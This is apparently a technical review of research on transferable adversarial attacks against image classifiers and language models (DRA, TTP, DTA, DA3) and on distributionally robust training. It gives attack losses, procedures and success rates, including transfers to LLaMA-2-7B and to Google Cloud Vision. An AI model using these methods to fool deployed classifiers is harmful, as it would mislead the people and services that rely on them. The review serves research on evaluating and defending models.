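Separately trained models have different class boundaries, but they usually learn from similar data. In *Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022) argue that any of these models should therefore struggle to classify an image moved to where its class is rare, and that all of them should assign it to another class if it is moved to where that class is common. In *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021) similarly argue that attacks relying on class boundaries transfer badly because the boundaries change from model to model.

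The argument for transfer assumes that models that share data also share mistakes, that the attacker can find the direction in which a class becomes rarer or more common, and that a small change can go far enough in that direction.

An unusual image doesn't necessarily cause an error. Networks usually still recognise the object in a photograph with faint random noise, even though the noise makes it unlike most training photographs. The targeted version of the attack can move an image only part of the way towards a target class such as corn, because an image that really showed corn would no longer be an adversarial example. That partial change must already be enough for the models to classify it as corn.

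A linear target model shows how much agreement transfer needs. Suppose its nearest error is at distance $d$, and the attacker moves the image by $\varepsilon$ at an angle $\theta$ to the shortest route. The attack transfers if

$$\varepsilon\cos\theta\ \ge\ d .$$

If the budget is 16 times $d$, a cosine of 1/16 is enough for the attack to transfer, so even a loosely related source model will work. If adversarial training raises $d$ to half the budget, the cosine must be at least 1/2. Transfer therefore depends on the target's margins as well as on what the two models share.

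### Moving images out of their class

The distribution-relevant attack (DRA) of Zhu and colleagues starts with the second premise. The gradient $\nabla_x\log p_D(x|y)$ points in the direction in which images of class $y$ become more common fastest. Nobody can compute it, because the density $p_D$ is unknown. PGD follows a different gradient, $\nabla_x\log p_\theta(y|x)$, which comes from the source model's confidence in the label. DRA tunes the source model to bring the two gradients together, by reducing

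$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\nabla_x\log p_\theta(y|x)-\nabla_x\log p_D(x|y)\big\|^2 .$$

Expanding the square gives a constant, a term that involves only the model, and a product that contains the unknown gradient. Integration by parts removes the unknown gradient from the product, provided that the density vanishes far from the data. Up to the constant, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{match}}=\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_x\log p_\theta(y|x)\|^2+2\,\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\nabla_x^2\log p_\theta(y|x)\big).$$

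The trace is the sum of the second derivatives of $\log p_\theta$ with respect to each colour value. Computing them all would take too long, so the algorithm draws one random vector $v$ per image and uses $v^{\mathsf T}\nabla_x^2\log p_\theta\,v$, which equals the trace on average.

Zhu and colleagues add this loss, with a weight of 6, to the usual classification loss and tune a pretrained network for 20 epochs on ImageNet. For a ResNet-50, each epoch takes eight hours on one graphics processor. They then run ordinary PGD on the tuned network.

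The test used 5,000 ImageNet photographs that all the source models had classified correctly, with a perturbation budget of 16/255 and ten steps. The table gives the percentage of images that each target misclassified when the source was a ResNet-50. The middle column shows the best of five other transfer attacks, all run on the untuned network.

| Target model | PGD | Best other attack | DRA |
|---|---|---|---|
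| VGG-19 | 53.00 | 83.56 | 98.26 |
| DenseNet-121 | 55.62 | 88.40 | 99.56 |
| Inception-v3 | 20.86 | 54.60 | 95.56 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 17.60 | 46.78 | 92.56 |
| ViT-B/16 | 3.82 | 18.82 | 58.46 |

The first four targets are convolutional networks, like the source. The fifth is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, and DRA misleads it much less often. The attack also worked on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returns a list of labels. In a test on 500 images, the correct label was missing from the list for 86.6% of the images altered by DRA and 50.6% of those altered by PGD.

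The gains are smaller on CIFAR-10. With a ResNet-18 as the source, a VGG-19 as the target and a budget of 4/255, DRA succeeded on 61.97% of images, compared with about 43.5% for PGD. The smaller budget makes the gain hard to compare with the ImageNet result.

### Does the tuned model follow the data?

If the two gradients matched exactly, the classifier would have a very high cross-entropy. Suppose each class follows a normal distribution in $n$ dimensions. If the gradients agreed everywhere, $\log p_\theta(y|x)$ would equal $\log p_D(x|y)$ plus a constant. A probability can't exceed 1, so the constant would have to keep $\log p_\theta(y|x)$ at or below zero even at the peak of the density. The log density of a random draw is on average $n/2$ below the peak, so the average cross-entropy would be at least $n/2$. With ten dimensions that is 5, which is worse than the 2.30 from guessing among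 ten classes. An ImageNet photograph at the usual size has 150,528 values, so the cross-entropy would be at least 75,264.

The tuning can therefore achieve only a partial match, and it lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy on clean images from 76.13% to 61.06%.

The loss might help for reasons that have nothing to do with the density. Its first term alone is a penalty on steep gradients, a common way to make a network smoother. The second term works differently. Take a ReLU network with two classes, let $p$ be the probability it gives the true label, and let $G$ be the squared length of the difference between the gradients of its two scores. Within a linear region, the matching loss for one image is

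$$G\,(1-p)(1-3p).$$

For a correctly classified image this is negative, and it becomes more negative as $G$ grows, so minimizing the loss makes the scores respond more strongly to the input. For a fixed $G$ it is lowest at $p=2/3$, so minimizing it also makes a confident network less confident. Both effects could change how well an attack transfers, whether or not the gradient has come to resemble that of the data.

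Zhu and colleagues varied the weight of the matching loss. Transfer dropped sharply when they made the weight negative, which pushes the two gradients apart, and improved when they made it positive, though not steadily. They take this as support for their account. But a negative weight reverses all the effects of the loss, including those on confidence and steepness, so the comparison can't show which effect matters. They also did not compare DRA with a plain gradient penalty.

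Their other evidence has a similar weakness. The out-of-distribution detector Energy rates DRA's images as less natural than PGD's. But Energy scores images using a classifier's own outputs, so an attack that weakens those outputs in many networks will look like a move away from the data. The correlation between the perturbations that two source networks produce for the same image is more telling. It was around zero for PGD and clearly higher for DRA. Tuning evidently makes perturbations from different networks point in more similar directions, though not necessarily toward regions where the data thin out.

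### Moving images into another class

Naseer and colleagues' method, transferable targeted perturbations (TTP), trains a generator, a network that alters any photograph so that a classifier should assign it to one chosen class. Each target class needs its own generator, trained on 50,000 ImageNet images of all kinds and 1,300 of the target class. The generator smooths its output slightly and clips each colour value to within 16/255 of the original.

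A frozen source model receives both the altered images $x'_i$ and real images $t_i$ of the target class. If $\sigma(x)$ is the list of probabilities that the source model gives its 1,000 outputs, the main loss is

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\sigma(x'_i)\,\|\,\sigma(t_i)\big)+\mathrm{KL}\big(\sigma(t_i)\,\|\,\sigma(x'_i)\big)\Big].$$

Adding the two directions makes the measure symmetric. A second loss does the same for rotated, cropped or recoloured versions of the source images. A third loss compares the similarity between images in a batch with the similarity between real target images.

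Naseer and colleagues call this distribution matching, but the main loss compares one altered image with one randomly chosen target image at a time, so it doesn't reward a match between the two sets. Suppose the source model gives half the target images probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for two classes, and the other half 0.5 and 0.5. If the altered images reproduced this mixture, half the random pairs would differ and the average loss would be 0.44. If every altered image got 0.7 and 0.3, the loss would be only 0.22. The generator therefore gets a lower loss by moving every image's outputs toward the middle of the target class than by matching the class's spread. In effect, the loss replaces the single label "fire truck" with all the outputs the model gives for real fire trucks, including the probabilities it assigns to similar vehicles.

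Zhu and colleagues compared TTP with several rivals. Simple is an iterative attack on each image separately. CDA also trains a generator, but with a version of cross-entropy for the chosen label. The table gives the share of images, in per cent, that reached the attacker's label, averaged over ten target classes:

| Source and target | PGD | Simple | CDA | TTP | DRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | 2.68 | 57.78 | 75.42 | 83.68 | 94.23 |
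| ResNet-50 to Inception-v3 | 0.60 | 15.50 | 35.24 | 46.47 | 75.93 |
| DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 | 1.78 | 41.74 | 56.85 | 71.00 | 92.36 |
| VGG-19 to DenseNet-121 | 0.31 | 13.79 | 17.26 | 46.58 | 85.65 |

The gain from TTP's losses depends heavily on the source model. With a ResNet-50 as the source and DenseNet-121 as the target, a generator trained with an ordinary label loss reaches 75%, and TTP adds only eight points. With VGG-19 as the source, TTP nearly triples CDA's rate.

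An ablation by Naseer and colleagues comes closest to isolating the effect of matching distributions. They attacked a VGG-16 trained on pictures with altered textures, using a ResNet-50 as the source model. Generators trained with the main loss alone had more than twice the transfer rate of generators trained with cross-entropy, and adding the altered source images produced another large increase. This is good evidence that the loss helps, but the loss also uses the source model's responses to real images of the target class, which cross-entropy training does not. That extra information may matter more than any match between distributions.

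### Is shared data enough?

TTP offers some support for the first premise. Naseer and colleagues also used MoCo, a network trained on unlabelled images, as the source model. MoCo has no class boundaries for the attack to copy, but the attack still transferred better than the two generator attacks that relied on a labelled classifier. Models that haven't learned the same labels can evidently still have enough in common for a targeted attack to transfer.

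Other results show that shared training data are not enough for an attack to transfer. A TTP generator trained on four ResNets made DenseNet-121 give the attacker's chosen label for 94.39% of images, but succeeded on only 1.24% against a ResNet-50 adversarially trained with a small perturbation budget of 1/255. All these networks were trained on ImageNet, and the ResNet-50 has the same architecture as one of the four source networks. DRA reached 24.22% on this kind of target, far more than TTP but much less than on networks without adversarial training.

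Attacks also transfer better between models with similar architectures. Targeted attacks built on a ResNet-152 transferred better to a ResNet-50 than to a ResNet-18, although the ResNet-18 is the weaker classifier. Attacks transferred more easily between ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, which both have connections that skip layers, than from either to VGG-19. These results suggest that transfer depends on the models' design as well as the data.

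The kind of images a generator learns to alter may matter less than one would expect. TTP generators trained on paintings transferred to photographs almost as well as generators trained on photographs, and did slightly better from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121. Success seems to depend mainly on learning to move images into the target class, and little on knowing the distribution they come from.

### Imitating successful attacks

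In *DTA*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) propose that adversarial examples follow their own distribution, close to that of clean images, and that an attacker can learn to sample from it. The distribution transform-based attack (DTA) learns from a collection of previously built attacks, without a loss that pushes images towards or away from anything.

For CIFAR-10, the collection comes from PGD on a ResNet-50. For SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, it comes from an attack with momentum on three networks together. A conditional normalizing flow then learns to produce similar images. The flow is an invertible network $f_\theta$ that turns random noise $z$ into an altered image $x'$, given features $c$ of the clean image. Because it is invertible, the training can maximise the exact likelihood of each collected example:

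$$\log p(x'|c)=\log p_z\big(f_\theta^{-1}(x';c)\big)+\log\left|\det\frac{\partial f_\theta^{-1}(x';c)}{\partial x'}\right| .$$

The second term accounts for how much the flow stretches or squeezes the space around $x'$. The flow uses VGG-19 features as conditions because raw pixels worked poorly. A second training step keeps the generated images close to the collected ones. When Liu and colleagues inverted the collected examples, the resulting noise didn't have the mean and spread they had assumed. They measured both and drew new noise to match, which made the attack more successful.

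In DTA, the attacker draws samples for an image and sends them to the target model until one succeeds. In tests on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, DTA misled a VGG-16 on 69.35% of images within 100 queries, compared with 18.26% for Bandits, the next best attack. With 500 queries, DTA reached 73.57% and the next best attack, RayS, reached 37.97%. At 16/255, the two were almost equal after 500 queries, with 80.59% for DTA and 80.32% for RayS.

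These competing attacks search for an error by querying the target and don't use a source model, so the comparison provides little evidence about transfer. It mainly shows that a good first guess reduces the number of queries needed. A fairer test would be to try up to 100 PGD images on the target, all generated with the same ResNet-50 but from different random starts.

The query counts also limit how often attacks could have transferred on the first try. At 8/255, the median successful attack on VGG-16 needed three queries, so at most half the successes came on the first try, or no more than 35% of images. At 16/255, the median was one query, so the first try succeeded on at least 38% of images.

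Liu and colleagues report that a flow trained on ImageNet also produces effective attacks on other datasets. That is useful to an attacker, but it weakens the explanation that attacks transfer between models because the models share data. If the flow works on a dataset it was not trained on, it has probably learned patterns that disturb many networks, whatever they classify.

### Keeping altered text close to clean text

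*DA3* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) aims to keep adversarial sentences close to the training data. It found that models are less confident about sentences altered by BERT-Attack, an earlier method that replaces words, than about clean ones. The models' internal representations of the altered sentences also lie farther from those of the training data. A simple detector can use either difference to identify the altered sentences.

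Their distribution-aware adversarial attack (DA3) tunes a small set of added weights in BERT, a language model that can fill in missing words. The first part of its loss compares the probabilities of the original label and the wrong one:

$$\frac{e^{P(y_{\text{orig}})}}{e^{P(y_{\text{orig}})}+e^{P(y_{\text{adv}})}} .$$

The first part of the loss is low when the model confidently gives the wrong answer. The second part is the logarithm of the Mahalanobis distance between the altered sentence's representation and the training data. After tuning, the attack masks the most influential word, tries the tuned model's suggested replacements, and moves on to more words if needed.

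Wang and colleagues also adjust the success rate for detection. They count an attack only if it misleads the model and the detector misses it:

$$1-\frac{\text{failed attacks}+\text{successful attacks that the detector catches}}{\text{all attacks}} .$$

For the transfer test, they built the sentences with BERT and gave them to LLaMA-2-7B, a language model that Meta released in 2023. The tasks were to judge the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA), whether one text follows from another (RTE), and whether two sentences mean the same (MRPC). The table gives success rates in per cent, before any adjustment for detection:

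| Task | DA3 on BERT | DA3 on LLaMA-2-7B | Best other attack on LLaMA-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 77.17 | 29.42 | 26.61 |
| CoLA | 96.58 | 58.51 | 61.23 |
| RTE | 98.51 | 28.95 | 24.96 |
| MRPC | 99.16 | 17.92 | 15.47 |

DA3 leads on three tasks by two to four points, but it loses most of its white-box success when its attacks are transferred to other models. The results are averages over five prompts. Wang and colleagues report that DA3 also did best in most cases on Mistral-7B, another language model.

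DA3's lead over BERT-Attack doesn't seem to come from being harder to detect. When the two methods attacked LLaMA-2-7B, the confidence detector caught about 3% of each method's successful attacks on SST-2. On MRPC, it caught 32% of DA3's and 29% of BERT-Attack's. In the white-box experiments, dropping the confidence loss raised DA3's success rate on SST-2 from 77.17% to 98.26%, though detectors then caught more of the sentences. These ablations attacked BERT itself, so they don't show which part of the loss helps attacks transfer to other models.

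Some of the apparent transfer may come from changes in meaning. If replacing a word changes the right answer, any competent model will appear to fail. Three people judged 50 original and 50 altered examples for each of two tasks, MRPC and SST-2. On MRPC, their accuracy fell from 76% to 68%, and LLaMA-2-7B's accuracy on the full set also fell by eight points. The human sample is too small to settle whether changed meanings explain the model's drop, since eight points is only four examples. On SST-2, LLaMA-2-7B's accuracy fell by 26 points and the judges' by six, so changed meanings can't account for most of that drop.

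### Can leaving and staying both work?

DRA moves images out of their distribution to make attacks transfer, while DA3 keeps sentences within theirs for the same purpose. The two approaches don't necessarily conflict, because an input can leave the distribution of its class and still be within the distribution of the data as a whole.

Suppose two equally common classes follow normal distributions with standard deviation 1, centred at −2 and 2. Moving an input from −2 to 2 makes it about 3,000 times less probable under its own class but leaves its overall probability across both classes unchanged. Moving it to 0 makes it improbable under both classes and reduces its overall probability to 27% of what it was. As with the swap in the first section, a detector that ignores true labels could catch the move to 0 but not the move to 2.

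DA3 seems to move sentences from one class to the other. In a two-dimensional map of BERT's representations, the negative reviews it altered lie near clean positive ones, while those altered by BERT-Attack are scattered between the two classes. DRA's targeted version similarly pushes images towards a chosen class, but the Energy scores suggest that its untargeted version often pushes them outside the clean data distribution.

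The methods also count success differently. Zhu and colleagues count every input that misleads the target, while Wang and colleagues count only those that also escape a detector. An attack that misleads the target on 95% of inputs, with nine in ten of those detected, would score 95% by the first measure and 9.5% by the second. An attack that misleads it on 29%, with almost none detected, would score about 29% by both. Since one team altered photographs and the other sentences, and they used different detectors, their results don't show whether staying close to clean data helps or harms transfer.

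### Other reasons an attack might transfer

Most of DRA's gain comes from changing the source model. Six attacks run on the original ResNet-50 misled Inception-v3 on 21% to 54% of images. When run on the tuned network, the same attacks succeeded on 93% to 97%, so the choice of attack hardly mattered. The tuned network isn't a better classifier in the usual sense, and accuracy evidently isn't what makes a good source model. A ResNet-50 with 80.67% clean accuracy gave PGD a transfer rate of only 19.38% to Inception-v3, about the same as the original network.

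Smoothness is one possible explanation for why attacks transfer. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which making a network more linear improved transfer. This may help because an attack at a flatter loss peak still works when the target model's peak is slightly displaced. Suppose an attack finds an input where the source model's loss peaks at 5, and the target model has the same peak a distance of 1 away. If the loss falls by $\tfrac{k}{2}s^2$ at a distance $s$ from the peak, the target's loss at that input is 4.5 for a flat peak with $k=1$, but only 1 for a sharp peak with $k=8$. White-box tests can't distinguish between the two peaks because both have the same height.

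Generators may find flatter peaks because one set of weights has to work for 50,000 images, which makes it hard to exploit a quirk that the source model shows on only a few. TTP's altered source images would strengthen this effect, since the perturbation must still work after rotation and cropping. This could explain much of the difference between generators and attacks on single images without involving the target distribution.

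Using several source models also improves transfer. Suppose each model's gradient is the sum of a shared part of length 1 and a private part of length 3, with all these parts at right angles to one another. An attack that follows one source model's gradient has a cosine similarity of 0.10 with the target's gradient. Averaging four source gradients raises this to 0.18, and averaging very many raises it to 0.32. Naseer and colleagues raised TTP's success on ResNet-50 from 45.87% to 71.68% by replacing a single VGG-19 with four VGG networks. Averaging emphasizes whatever the source models share, which may come from the data, the architecture or the training method.

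Weak baselines exaggerate some of the gains. Targeted attacks need many steps, and Zhu and colleagues used 300 for DRA. But with VGG-19 or DenseNet-121 as the source, their targeted PGD results match those of Naseer and colleagues to the second decimal place on the networks tested in both papers, so they probably reused the older figures. Simple, which like PGD works on each image separately, does far better than PGD in the same comparison. The true gain from a distributional method is therefore much smaller than the gap between 1% and 80%, though the distributional method still does better than Simple.

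One baseline was stronger than its label suggests. Zhu and colleagues list TTP results for attacks on specially trained networks under ResNet-50, but these match the results of Naseer and colleagues for a generator trained on four ResNets. The headings also give different training budgets for two of the target networks, so their figures may not be comparable.

All the models attacked in these experiments date from 2023 or earlier. The image models, except Google's service, are classifiers with a fixed list of labels, and the language models have about seven billion parameters. High transfer rates between ImageNet classifiers are weak evidence about the much larger models of 2026, which are trained on far broader data and often handle images and text together.

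### An experiment that could isolate the distribution

To test DRA, researchers could fine-tune five copies of one ResNet-50 on the same images for the same number of epochs. The first copy would get no extra loss, the second only the gradient penalty, the third a loss that only lowers confidence, and the fourth the full matching loss. The fifth would get the full loss computed on images with shuffled labels, which keeps the form of the loss but removes the link between each class and its images. The researchers would adjust the loss weights until the copies had similar clean accuracy and gradient sizes. If only the full loss with the correct labels gave high transfer, the result would support the explanation from the data distribution.

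A similar test for TTP would keep the generator, the images and the number of steps fixed, and change only what the generator is trained to match: the label alone, the average output for real target images, or the outputs for individual target images. A fourth version would use a loss that compares whole sets, such as MMD. If matching the average output worked as well as the others, the benefit would come from a more informative label, not from the spread of the target class.

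The choice of target models matters as much as the choice of loss. Researchers could train both a ResNet and a vision transformer on each of two collections of photographs of the same classes from different sources. An attack built on one ResNet should mislead the transformer trained on the same collection more often than the other ResNet if shared training data matter more than architecture, and less often if architecture matters more. Running the same detectors on every altered set would also show whether the images that transfer best lie inside or outside the data distribution.

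## Does training against distributional attacks make models more robust?

In the main experiment on images, training against a shared-budget attack raised accuracy under that attack by 1 to 10 percentage points. It is uncertain whether the networks would also resist a better attack, because the researchers tested them with the same kind of attack used in training. The evidence is firmer in option hedging, where networks trained this way did better on new, unperturbed data.

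Distributionally robust training looks for the weights that do best against the worst distribution in a Wasserstein ball:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{Q\,:\,W_p(P,Q)\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,L(x,y).$$

Training alternates between the two problems. An attack alters the data while the weights are fixed, then an ordinary training step lowers the loss on the altered data, which is now held fixed. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut because, under suitable conditions, the gradient of the worst-case loss with respect to the weights equals the gradient computed at the worst distribution.

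Training can only lower the loss that a real attack finds. That loss can fall because the network has become more robust, or because its loss surface has changed in a way that makes that particular attack fail.

### A case with an exact answer

In linear regression, the attacker's problem has an exact solution. Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, consider a model that predicts a number $y$ as $\beta\cdot x$. Let $r_i$ be the size of its error on input $i$. Moving that input by $t_i$ can increase the error by at most $t_i\|\beta\|_*$, so for $p\ge2$ the worst average squared error is

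$$\max_{t_i\ge0}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(r_i+t_i\|\beta\|_*\big)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n t_i^{\,p}\le\varepsilon^p .$$

For $p$ below 2, the worst-case error is infinite. At $p=1$, for example, moving a fraction $w$ of the probability mass a distance $\varepsilon/w$ uses the whole budget and adds roughly $\varepsilon^2\|\beta\|_*^2/w$ to the average squared error, which grows without limit as $w$ shrinks.

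At $p=\infty$ every $t_i$ equals $\varepsilon$, which gives ordinary adversarial training. At $p=2$ the maximum is

$$\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac1n\textstyle\sum_i r_i^2}+\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*\Big)^2 .$$

If the attacker measures the size of a move by the largest change to any feature, minimising this expression is the same as square-root Lasso, an established method that penalises the sum of the coefficients' absolute values.

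Suppose two inputs have errors of 1 and 3, with $\|\beta\|_*=1$ and $\varepsilon=1$. The per-sample attacker raises the errors to 2 and 4, for a mean squared error of 10. The attacker with a shared budget at $p=2$ moves the inputs by 0.45 and 1.34, in proportion to their errors, and raises the mean squared error to 10.47. If both errors were the same size, the two attackers would make the same moves, because moving either input by a given amount would increase the mean squared error equally.

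Stefansson and colleagues show that the trained models also coincide when the budget is very large or, with more parameters than data points, very small. With a large enough budget, the best model sets all its coefficients to zero and ignores its inputs, so no attack can affect it. This happens once

$$\varepsilon\ \ge\ \frac{\|X^{\mathsf T}y\|}{n^{1/p}\,\|y\|_q},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1,$$

where the rows of $X$ are the inputs. With two outputs of 1 and 3, the threshold is 12% higher at $p=\infty$ than at $p=2$. At small budgets, a model with more parameters than data points can fit every point exactly, provided that the inputs are linearly independent. All its errors are then zero, and the worst-case loss is $\varepsilon^2\|\beta\|_*^2$ for every $p\ge2$. Both kinds of training choose the exact fit with the smallest coefficients.

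Models trained between these extremes generally differ, but perhaps not much in ordinary accuracy. Stefansson and colleagues prove that the error in estimating the true relationship shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt n$ for every $p$ from 2 to $\infty$. If only a few features matter and the inputs aren't too strongly correlated, it shrinks at least as fast as $1/n$. In both cases the right budget doesn't depend on how noisy the outputs are. Simulations with $p$ at 2, 3, 6 and $\infty$ agreed with these rates. These results are upper limits on the error, so $p$ could still matter in a particular problem, and they concern predictions at the training inputs rather than on shifted data.

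### Fixing the price of movement

A neural network has no such formula. Sinha and colleagues made the problem trainable by using the dual form, in which all inputs share one price of movement, and choosing that price in advance:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\ \max_{x'}\big[L(x',y)-\gamma\,\|x'-x\|^2\big].$$

A large enough penalty weight $\gamma$ makes the attack easy to compute. Suppose that moving an input by $r$ raises its loss by $3r+r^2$, and the attacker's net gain is $3r+r^2-\gamma r^2$. If $\gamma=5$, the gain has a single peak at $r=0.375$, which gradient ascent will find. If $\gamma$ is 1 or less, the gain grows without limit as $r$ increases. More generally, the subtracted penalty must curve downwards more sharply than the loss curves upwards for the gain to have a single peak.

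Under this condition, training has convergence guarantees similar to those of ordinary training. The result also comes with a certificate that, for any budget $\varepsilon$, the worst-case average loss is at most the penalised loss plus $\gamma\varepsilon^2$. A statistical version of the certificate covers the distribution the training data came from.

The certificate requires a smooth loss, so it doesn't cover networks with ReLU units, whose gradients are discontinuous. It bounds only the surrogate loss, and a model with a lower worst-case surrogate loss can still make more errors. The bound is also loose when the penalty on perturbations doesn't suit the perturbation budget, and *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* points out that a penalty fixed in advance isn't guaranteed to match the budget well.

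The size of the attack that a given penalty produces can also change during training. When the loss has a constant slope, halving that slope halves how far the attacker moves the data under the same penalty, so the attack weakens as the network improves.

### Standard methods as special cases

Bui, Le and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Wasserstein Distributional Robustness Framework for Adversarial Training*, did not get reasonable results with the fixed-penalty method. They instead adjust the penalty during training, and show that several standard methods are special cases of their framework.

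One of these is TRADES, a widely used method from 2019 that balances accuracy against stability. If $h_\theta(x)$ is the list of probabilities the network gives the labels, TRADES minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[L(x,y)+\beta\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(h_\theta(x')\,\|\,h_\theta(x)\big)\Big].$$

The cross-entropy $L$ is low when the network labels the clean image correctly. The KL term is low when the network's prediction stays nearly the same for nearby images, whether or not that prediction is right. A higher $\beta$ gives the KL term more weight. Another special case, MART, multiplies the KL term by one minus the probability the network assigns to the true label, so images where that probability is low count more.

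TRADES compares an altered image with its original, so Bui and colleagues store two copies of each image with its label. The attacker may move only one of them, because changing the other copy or the label has infinite cost. They then make any move longer than $\varepsilon$ infinitely expensive as well. If $g(x')$ is the loss on an altered image and $c(x',x)$ the cost of the move, the dual problem is

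$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\varepsilon+\mathbb{E}\,\max_{x'}\big[g(x')-\lambda\,c(x',x)\big]\Big\}.$$

No permitted move shifts an image by more than $\varepsilon$, so the penalty subtracts at most $\lambda\varepsilon$, and the first term adds $\lambda\varepsilon$ back. The best value of $\lambda$ is therefore zero, and the attacker maximises the loss within $\varepsilon$ of each image, as in TRADES. By the same argument, replacing $g$ with the loss used in ordinary PGD training gives PGD training.

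To go beyond a per-sample attack, the method replaces the infinite cost beyond $\varepsilon$ with a steep but finite one. After each batch, it increases the weight on this cost if the average cost was above $\varepsilon$ and decreases it if the average was below. In practice, the attack stays close to a per-sample one. Over the course of training on CIFAR-10, the largest change to a colour value in each image, averaged across images, rose only from 0.031 to 0.034, and no colour value moved more than 10% past the limit.

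The change still helped under AutoAttack, which is stronger than the attack used in training. The table gives accuracy in per cent on 1,000 test images, before and after switching each method to its distributional version:

| Method | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-100, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 88.9 → 90.0 | 42.5 → 44.8 | 39.3 → 41.9 |
| TRADES | 90.9 → 92.2 | 49.1 → 49.9 | 46.7 → 47.8 |
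| MART | 90.6 → 92.3 | 48.2 → 49.1 | 44.8 → 48.5 |

The smallest gain is eight images in a thousand. On a larger network and the full CIFAR-10 test set, the gains were between 0.5 and 0.9 points. Ordinary PGD training with a slightly larger limit of 0.034 improved accuracy by an average of 0.75 points over six attack sizes, while the distributional version improved it by 3.08, so the larger limit doesn't explain the gains.

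Some of the MNIST results look too good. When Bui and colleagues raised the attack's limit from 0.3 to 0.4, accuracy under PGD was 0.6% for the model trained with TRADES and 94.5% for the one trained with its distributional version. They ran AutoAttack only at 0.3, where it lowered the second model's accuracy about five points further than PGD did. At 0.4, PGD may have failed to find perturbations that would fool that model.

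All these attacks limit each image separately, so the results don't measure robustness to a shared budget.

### Fine-tuning against a shared budget

*Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* does train and test with a shared budget. It keeps the structure of TRADES but lets the attacker distribute the changes across the dataset:

$$\min_\theta\Big\{\mathbb{E}_P\,L(x,y)+\beta\max_{W_2\text{ budget }\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}\,\tilde L\big(f_\theta(x),f_\theta(x')\big)\Big\}.$$

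The attack and the training step need different versions of $\tilde L$. Wasserstein PGD uses the rectified loss ReDLR, which is flat for misclassified images, so the attack doesn't use its perturbation budget on them. Training needs a gradient on those images to correct the errors, so it uses cross-entropy.

Sharing the budget also causes a practical problem. The length of each image's move depends on $\Upsilon$, the average gradient size over the whole training set, which changes with every update of the weights. The method estimates $\Upsilon$ from a random tenth of the training images and gives each batch of 512 a budget of

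$$\varepsilon_B=\varepsilon\,\frac{\Upsilon_B}{\Upsilon},$$

where $\Upsilon_B$ is the same average over the batch. A batch with gradients twice as large as usual gets twice the budget. If the weights stayed fixed and $\Upsilon$ were exact, the batches together would use exactly the total. This attack was weaker than one on the whole dataset, leaving up to 7.3 points more accuracy on the networks before fine-tuning.

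The experiment started from five CIFAR-10 networks that other researchers had already trained to resist per-sample attacks. Fine-tuning lasted at most 20 epochs and used only original CIFAR-10 photographs. It either replaced the last layer with random weights and trained that layer alone, or added a little noise to the whole network and trained every layer. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after, for the best setting on each network, with a budget of 8/255:

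| Network (first author) | Extra training data | Clean | Per-sample attack | Shared budget, $p=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang (TRADES) | None | 84.92 → 83.71 | 57.05 → 59.99 | 42.99 → 50.53 |
| Chen | None | 86.54 → 85.44 | 60.14 → 62.12 | 43.76 → 53.42 |
| Gowal | Real photographs | 89.48 → 85.93 | 66.44 → 63.39 | 50.99 → 52.14 |
| Cui | 20 million synthetic images | 92.16 → 88.88 | 70.92 → 68.71 | 53.16 → 58.02 |
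| Wang | 20 million synthetic images | 92.44 → 91.45 | 70.62 → 69.19 | 52.14 → 55.93 |

Accuracy under the shared budget rose for every network. The gains averaged 8.6 points for networks trained without extra data and 4.3 points for those trained on synthetic images. The smallest gain, 1.15 points, was for the network trained on additional real photographs, whose clean and per-sample accuracy each fell by more than three points.

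Fine-tuning on the original photographs may have undone some of what the last three networks had learned from their extra data. All three lost per-sample accuracy, which fits this explanation, although the paper's abstract describes that accuracy as maintained. Five networks are too few to confirm this, especially since the best settings differed. The two networks trained on synthetic images did best when only the last layer was fine-tuned, but doing the same to the TRADES network lowered its accuracy under both attacks.

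Another limitation is that the results compare each fine-tuned network with its starting point, rather than with a copy fine-tuned for just as long with ordinary TRADES. Per-sample accuracy rose on the first two networks, so some of their improvement may have come from further training of any kind.

### A distribution around each input

A network can learn to resist one attack and remain helpless against another with the same budget. In experiments from *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, a CIFAR-10 network trained against FGSM classified 79.86% of images correctly under FGSM but only 0.12% under 20 steps of PGD. The method in that paper tries to prevent this by training on a variety of perturbations. For each input $x_i$, it learns a distribution $p_i$ of perturbations $\delta$, all within the usual per-sample limit:

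$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_{p_i}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p_i}L(x_i+\delta,y_i)+\lambda H(p_i)\Big\}.$$

$H$ is the entropy, which is higher for a more spread-out distribution. Without the entropy term, the attacker would put all the weight on the single worst perturbation, because an average can't exceed the largest value in it. The method would then become ordinary adversarial training.

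If the distribution can take any form, the best choice gives each perturbation a weight proportional to $e^{L/\lambda}$. Suppose three perturbations produce losses of 2, 1.9 and 0.5:

| $\lambda$ | Loss 2 | Loss 1.9 | Loss 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 73% | 27% | almost 0% |
| 1 | 47% | 43% | 10% |

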